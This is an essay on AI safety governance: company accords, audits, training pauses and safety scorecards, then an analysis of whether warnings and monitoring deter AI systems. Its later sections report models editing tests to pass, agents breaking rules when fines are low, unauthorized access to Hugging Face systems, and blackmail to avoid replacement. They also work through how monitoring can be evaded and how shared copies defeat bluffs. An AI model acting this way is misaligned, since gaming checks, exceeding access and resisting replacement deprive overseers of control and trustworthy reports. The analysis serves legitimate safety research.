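An auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient, and one who can't publish adds little to what the public knows. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, pointed out that the companies were proposing to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). He also said it was unclear whether evaluators based inside the companies could investigate thoroughly and stay independent. Stosz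 now works for a firm that evaluates models, so he has a stake in how audits work.

The federal government has done more to coordinate its own work than to enforce the accord. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On the day of the accord, he also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, a highly visible change that does not reduce risk.

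### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of AI developers from 2028. The Future of Life Institute lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws its reviewers took into account. A company can't escape a legal duty by editing its own policy, and it can't easily excuse a failed audit by saying its rivals are moving faster.

An audit required by law can still become a compliance ritual. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own policy, the company can pass by writing one that is easy to follow. The audit would be more useful if the auditor tested whether the safeguards work and reported what the company did about earlier findings. Legislators also have to fund enforcement, or violations may go unpunished, as those involving airport workers' badges reportedly did.

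The companies may also help change the law before the audits begin. By late October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Thezvi found the draft stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it would be better than passing nothing. Depending on its terms, such a law could cancel the Illinois audits or replace them with better ones.

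On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules stricter than the accord. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the most capable models, and regulators could block their release and even their training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also wanted limits on using AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic risks little by calling for such a law while Congress seems unlikely to pass it. Backing a particular bill that had a good chance of passing and would slow the company down would be better evidence of its intentions.

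### What a pause costs

When a company has already taken a precaution at its own expense, outsiders don't have to rely on its promises about the future. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in August and September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems. The Associated Press reported that when OpenAI was asked about its motives, it cited its pause in training its most advanced models.

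If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and a two-week pause leaves a fifth of its computing capacity idle, the pause wastes about $77 million. The company wastes less if it can use the machines to serve customers instead, but it may lose sales because its next model comes out later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its pause didn't keep it from selling new models for long.

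Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to Mathur, the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. Customers therefore won't notice the delay until the new model would have been ready.

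Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. It would give Anthropic time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Some of this work would be worthwhile even for a company that cared only about profit. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and stolen weights would hurt its business as well as the public. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had recently gone public, and its shares were up 8 percent that day, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cited the Financial Times. One day's trading can't show why, but if investors reward caution, a careless company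 might also announce a delay. The pause would then be weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions, though the added security would protect people just as well.

Refusing business can be a clearer signal. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei has also pointed to the company's delay of a model called Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that such decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

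### What the scorecards found

These cases come from the companies that make the most news, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed an earlier set of pledges in 2023 and 2024. The eight pledges covered matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. The researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording.

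Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors. They traced much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, the companies promised to advance privacy without explaining what would count as doing so.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average for that category was 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 percent, but their scores for individual companies fit the 17 percent figure.

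A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, so the company may have kept it without disclosing that. Secrecy is easiest to justify for security, where the scores were lowest. High scores can also mislead. The pledge to label AI-generated images and sound scored 92 percent, partly because the researchers counted companies that made no image or sound models as having kept it.

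A high score also doesn't show that the pledges worked. Every company reported what its models could do, but most would probably have done so without a pledge, because these reports also help sell the models. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program to detect insider threats. To measure the pledges' effect, researchers would have to compare each company's practices before and after it signed, ideally alongside similar companies that didn't sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to keep each pledge and what they changed because of it.

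The latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, relies more on judgment. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, up to June 3, and five of the companies also answered its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

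| Company | Evidence of keeping White House pledges, 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 (D+) |

The other five companies in the index scored below 1: Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). The index gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C fits the grade boundaries, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

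The same companies do much better on the first scorecard because Wang and colleagues give points for published evidence that a company took a promised step, while the index's reviewers judge how good the step was. A company can earn a point from Wang and colleagues for having outsiders test its model, even if the index's reviewers criticize it for paying those testers or for letting its own staff use the model widely before the tests were finished.

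All nine companies did badly on preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The best grade was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviewers also complained that few companies state their danger thresholds as numbers. Without a number, a threshold is closer to a statement of principle, because nobody can show that a model has crossed it. Another complaint was that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group.

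The index has biases. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators. These include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse both and still have good safeguards. The grades are better evidence of how openly and thoroughly companies manage risk than of how much risk remains.

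### Counting safety staff

A company's spending on safety may be more informative than its policies, but outsiders can rarely see it. In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed to work on safety. They declined to tell her, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. According to Mint, the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, or about 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

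Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It counted broadly, including people with generic job titles, safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty programs. It probably also missed staff whose profiles don't mention safety, so the figure could be too high or too low.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic objected that safety work was part of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 people "materially understates" its safety staff. That is plausible, since an engineer who secures the servers may reduce risk without having "safety" in her title. But nobody can check the claim unless the company says whom it counts. Even twice the estimate would be less than 7 percent of the workforce.

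In November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after already moving dozens. That is a large increase relative to the disputed figure of 119, and taking engineers away from building models is a real sacrifice. But the number of employees moved doesn't measure how much risk they will remove. That may depend more on whether they can stop a release and whether the company follows their advice than on how many of them there are.

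### Whether the warnings are sincere

In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own technology could endanger humanity and called for regulation. Critics suspected a commercial motive. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the use of AI in war.

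In October, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that such theories are clearly false. He said experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. He cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. Some employees have also given up large sums to leave and issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

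Alexander's other main argument is that the companies' leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. They risked little by saying so, but they also had little to gain, which makes their statements more credible than the same words in a sales pitch.

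This is strong evidence against the theory that the leaders invented the danger to sell AI. It is weaker evidence about why they issue a particular warning now or favor a particular rule. Leaders who sincerely fear AI may still prefer the regulation that harms their companies least, perhaps without noticing.

Some critics accept that the companies are sincere about safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of their views on it are "very genuinely held", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He objects to letting them form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks the companies are concerned about safety but also feel "commercial anxiety" because cheaper Chinese models are catching up.

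### Sincere companies and weak protection

Kokotajlo believes the warnings are justified but doubts that the companies' response will protect anyone. Alexander counts him among the independent people who take the danger seriously, but Kokotajlo told Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

Karnofsky, who defends Anthropic's policy, wrote that neither the old version nor the new one could keep the risk low on a voluntary basis. If a company's customers take such a policy as proof that its models are safe, the policy can become security theater even though the people who wrote it are sincere.

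Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the total risk from AI. If one of them is sincere and halves the risk from its own models, the total falls by 10 percent. If half of that reduction is lost because some of its customers switch to less careful rivals, the total falls by only 5 percent. A law that made all five companies cut their risk by 20 percent would reduce the total by 20 percent, even if none of them believed in it.

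A company that is sincere about safety would achieve more if others copied it. Karnofsky hopes that good risk reports from Anthropic will put pressure on its rivals to publish their own. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute instead saw companies following each other in weakening their safety commitments, with several making their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

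## Whether bluffing can deter an AI system

AI companies' safeguards have to work against people who want to misuse a model, and perhaps against the model itself. Some are little more than warnings, such as a notice that the company reports dangerous requests to the police, or a line in a model's instructions saying that somebody will check its work. A warning that the company doesn't follow through on is a bluff, and whether it deters anything depends on the opponent.

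A person who misuses an AI system, for example to write phishing emails, is much like the thieves and smugglers discussed earlier. An AI system that plans works toward a goal by predicting where each possible step will lead and choosing among them. A company uses a training process to adjust a model so that it scores better. The process doesn't plan, but it tries many actions and reinforces whatever scores well. Any of the three can be an optimizing adversary, one that searches systematically for any gap that improves its results.

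The table applies the earlier conditions for a lasting bluff to each of the three opponents.

| What a lasting bluff needs | A person misusing an AI system | An AI system that plans | A training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief that the defense is strong | Possible | Possible, if warnings affect its choices | No, because it holds no beliefs |
| Something to lose | Usually money, access or freedom | Disputed | Only a lower score |
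| Costly tests | Only if refused requests lead to bans or delays | Only if someone responds to small violations | No, because failed attempts are a normal part of training |
| Little news of successes | Often not, because people share them online | Yes, unless copies share what they learn | No, because every result changes the same model |
| Some real catches | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | They matter only if they lower the score |

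### Why nobody can bluff a training process

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI models, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. The training process then makes high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose a model can write a program properly or take a shortcut that passes the tests without doing the job. Let q be the probability that it takes the shortcut, s the shortcut's average score and h the average score for honest work. In a simple version of the method, each round changes the model's tendency to take the shortcut in proportion to

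q·(1 − q)·(s − h)

If a shortcut scores higher during training, it becomes more common. A threat to punish cheating doesn't change what training rewards unless somebody also changes the scores.

Suppose honest work scores 0.6 on average and the shortcut scores 1. The company adds a monitor that catches the shortcut with probability d and gives it a score of −4 when it does. The shortcut's average score is then

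s = (1 − d) − 4d = 1 − 5d

which is below 0.6 only if d is above 0.08. A monitor that catches 5 percent of shortcuts leaves their average score at 0.75, so training still makes them more common. One that catches 10 percent lowers it to 0.5, and they become rarer.

This reverses the earlier result for human attackers, whose decisions depended on what they believed their chance of capture was, not on the true chance. When an AI system is trained, only the true chance of being caught affects what it learns. That chance may also fall during training, because training favors any kind of shortcut that the monitor misses.

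### How current models respond to warnings

A warning in a trained model's instructions can affect what the model does. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The instructions told the models to follow the specification, but also said that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. A model counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty test. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions also said that a human auditor would review every file change.

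Across the five models, the warning appeared to lower the odds of cheating by 40 percent, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 percent of runs without the warning and 75 percent with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed. Two of Anthropic's Claude models never cheated. Of two models added later, Kimi K3's rate fell from 95 percent to 43 percent with the warning, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. These comparisons between models were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test.

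The warning affected the reasoning of some models that it failed to deter. Among runs in which DeepSeek cheated, the share whose written reasoning mentioned the chance of detection rose from 18 percent without the warning to 53 percent with it. For Qwen, the share rose from 17 to 62 percent. The models may have cheated anyway because the warning named no penalty.

A plain rule worked much better. When Ozer and Nti added a statement that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of AI agents doing audit work, assumes that such an agent "has nothing to gain or lose", so pressure from a boss or colleague can only give it information. If that is right, an auditor's warning can only work by hinting at what the user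 wants, and a clear rule conveys this better.

Describing a weak penalty can even make a model less likely to follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers for a fictional company. A regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions gave only the rule, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the twelve. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent to 34 percent, and Gemma 4 31B from 100 percent to 48 percent. The fine only equaled the saving, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless an audit was certain.

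Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where a fine for late pickups led more parents to come late because they treated it as a price. But calculation doesn't explain all the results. Five models complied just as often after learning about the small fine as before. When the instructions said the rule wasn't mandatory, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18 percent of the time, even though an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The company would have paid the fines, so a model can respond to a penalty with nothing of its own at stake, because weighing the company's costs is part of its job.

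Current models may also miss incentives that nobody spells out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose what to report under different audit policies. When the instructions listed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always chose the one with the highest payoff, whether or not it was truthful. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often. A company that relies on an audit's design to deter its models may need to explain the consequences to them.

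### What an AI system has to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threats cannot deter an AI system that has nothing to lose. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as people and have different goals from their owners. The law treats such a system as property, so its owner may switch it off or reprogram it, and would want to after discovering that its goals differ. The system therefore expects to be switched off or reprogrammed however it behaves, and a threat of punishment "adds no marginal disincentive".

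The earlier threshold for deterrence, G/(G + K), gives the same answer. If the system faces shutdown whether or not it is caught, its loss from capture, K, is zero and the threshold is 1, so even a bluff that convinced it of a 99 percent chance of capture would fail.

Salib and Goldstein describe the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
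|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI system and the humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack, and each ends up with a payoff of 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

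Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Both sides could then profit from years of trade, which an attack would end. If trade added 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace, peace would be worth 6,000 and a surprise attack only 5,000. A system that expected humans to keep the peace would do better by keeping it too, though attacking would still be its best response to an attack. Courts would also have something to take away, so they could make penalties proportional to violations. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would achieve this on its own, because humans could not credibly promise to honor it as AI systems grew more capable.

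The legal scholar Noam Kolt is more doubtful that penalties can deter AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he points out that agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it isn't clear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter them. Designing them to value these things could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of its user's interests, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Salib and Goldstein don't propose building in such desires. They assume that a system with long-term goals will want money and computing power because these help with almost any goal. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether future systems will have long-term goals.

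Salib and Goldstein accept that their approach has limits. A system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and had no use for trade, would gain nothing from peace. Property rights might also help a moderately powerful system become that powerful, so they suggest legal duties against unsupervised self-improvement, with heavy penalties. The result also depends on the payoffs they chose.

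An off switch would not have to be perfectly reliable to make an attack risky for an AI system. Such a switch would be imperfect protection rather than theater, because the threat to the system would be real.

### Repeated attempts

A burglar who fails may go to prison, but a training process just tries again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of finding a gap, the probability of finding it at least once in n attempts is

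1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of finding a gap in a safeguard, the chance of finding it at least once is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 99.3 percent after 500. A tester who tries the safeguard ten times will probably miss a gap that an AI system is almost certain to find over hundreds of attempts in training.

A warning can delay a model's discovery of a gap, because the model may try the shortcut less often after reading it. If the chance of finding the gap falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per attempt, the probability of finding it within 500 attempts drops from 99.3 percent to 39 percent, but it returns to 99.3 percent after 5,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, since repeating the same failed idea 500 times would reveal little more than trying it once.

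The risk of capture changes the result for an attacker who has to stop once caught. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of capture, his chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 17 percent, however many attempts he plans.

Bans and delays can make repeated attempts to misuse an AI system slow and expensive. Suppose someone needs 100 requests on average to find a gap, the company bans him after every ten, and he spends $20 and an hour getting around each ban. He can expect to spend about $200 and ten hours in total. That should put off a bored teenager, though not a criminal who expects to make $50,000. A waiting time that starts at one minute and doubles after each refusal adds up to 17 hours after ten refusals. Both measures also inconvenience people whose harmless requests the system wrongly refuses, and the company has to take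 that into account.

### Copies that share what they learn

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the copies share no memory, later copies can't learn from one that broke a rule without consequences. A bluff that a thief would stop believing after getting away with several thefts can therefore work equally well in every new conversation.

This changes when copies pool their results. Suppose each copy starts with the belief from the earlier example, three failures in ten attempts, while the true chance of capture is 5 percent. If 100 copies each make one attempt and share the results, about five get caught, and their common estimate falls from 30 percent to

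(3 + 5)/(10 + 100) ≈ 7 percent

If they would attack whenever they put the chance below 20 percent, a single round of shared tests ends the bluff.

Copies of an AI system can share results through common notes, and a company passes those results on when it trains the next version on what earlier copies did. News reports and research papers may have the same effect if they enter a later model's training data. If a company publishes an experiment that used an empty warning, the same warning may work less well on later models.

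Sharing a goal could also reduce what each copy has to lose. If 1,000 copies work toward the same end, shutting down one leaves 999 to continue. To deter them, the company might have to penalize every copy for one copy's violation, for example by withdrawing the whole model.

### Monitoring that a system cannot predict

Deterrence may still work on an AI system that plans ahead and has something to lose. Suppose a company reviews a random quarter of the system's tasks and catches 90 percent of the violations in them. Each violation then has a 22.5 percent chance of being caught, which is enough to deter a system that would break the rules only if that chance were below 20 percent. The company could announce this policy without weakening it, as with the random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. But the policy works only if the system can't tell which tasks the company reviews, and some models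 behave differently when they detect a test.

A system might have something to lose even if it owns no property. If it wants to finish a project, its owner can take the project away. A system with hidden goals that differ from its owner's would also be shut down sooner if it were caught. This weakens Salib and Goldstein's claim that penalties add nothing, at least for a system that expects to keep those goals hidden for some time.

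The company also has to carry out the reviews it announces. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out audits. Each missed audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector can't. After enough missed audits, the firm expects few in the future, even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible.

Suppose a firm thinks its inspector is equally likely to be capable, and so to carry out an audit in half of all months, or constrained, and so to carry one out in 5 percent of months. The firm puts the chance of an audit in the first month at 27.5 percent. After three months without one, it puts the chance that the inspector is capable at about 13 percent and the chance of an audit in the next month at about 11 percent. An AI company with too few reviewers could lose its deterrent in the same way if its users or AI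 systems notice how rarely reviews happen. Completed audits would help restore the deterrent, even if they found nothing wrong.

### Whether AI systems are adversaries

Deterrence matters less if AI systems aren't looking for gaps. But Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that developers should prepare for such a search. In the dialogue, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, one character imagines a program that accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Random inputs would never hit one of these, even at a billion a second, but someone who understood the program might find one. The character says the optimization matters more than the adversary, because any process that systematically selects for unusual states can reach ones the designer never imagined.

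Yudkowsky distinguishes shallow defenses, which block a particular attack, from deeper ones that remove the need to block it. A programmer who fears password theft might encrypt the password file and hide the key. A deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but not to recover it. For AI, he concludes that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and count on obstacles to make it fail. A bluff is an especially shallow defense because it leaves the gap open and relies on the opponent not to test it.

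Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that computer security is a poor guide to training AI. A defense that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. But he argued that a training method that gives an AI system good values 99 percent of the time would be close to a full solution, since the training process wouldn't change itself to defeat the method. Pope also argued that training a model toward an objective doesn't make the model want that objective, just as water runs downhill but doesn't dig lakebeds deeper to sink further. He wrote that ChatGPT's users, not the model itself, were trying to make it misbehave.

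Pope grants that a badly misaligned system could become an adversary, but thinks developers should avoid creating one instead of trying to build defenses that could withstand it. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating one, but thinks this is much harder. Neither view leaves much use for bluffing. If Pope is right, good training does more than threats, and if Yudkowsky is right, a capable search will find the weakness that the bluff was meant to hide.

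A recent experiment by Ozer and Nti supports parts of both positions. Five of the seven models cheated in 65 to 100 percent of runs under the original instructions, with no sign that they were hostile. That fits Yudkowsky's point that models under pressure toward a score can exploit gaps without malice. But two models followed the specification without being told that it came first, and the other five followed it once they were given a clear rule, which fits Pope's view that better guidance can prevent the problem.

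What models said they would do was a poor guide to which of them would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the dishonest option in none of 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86 percent of the programming runs. A company that had only asked the model what it would do would have been falsely reassured.

Pope's claim that the pressure comes from users is also harder to apply to agents that work by themselves than to the chatbots of 2023. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to improve their scores. Ozer and Nti also cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models facing replacement in a simulated workplace took harmful actions such as blackmail. This behavior looks more like that of a planning adversary, but the researchers had built the scenario around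 a conflict.

None of these cases shows that a model has a lasting goal of its own that puts it in conflict with people. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept breaking a rule after its instructions had resolved every conflict between the rule and its task. No model did so in the 280 runs that Ozer and Nti conducted with the clear rule, though they caution that people who deploy agents can't foresee every such conflict.
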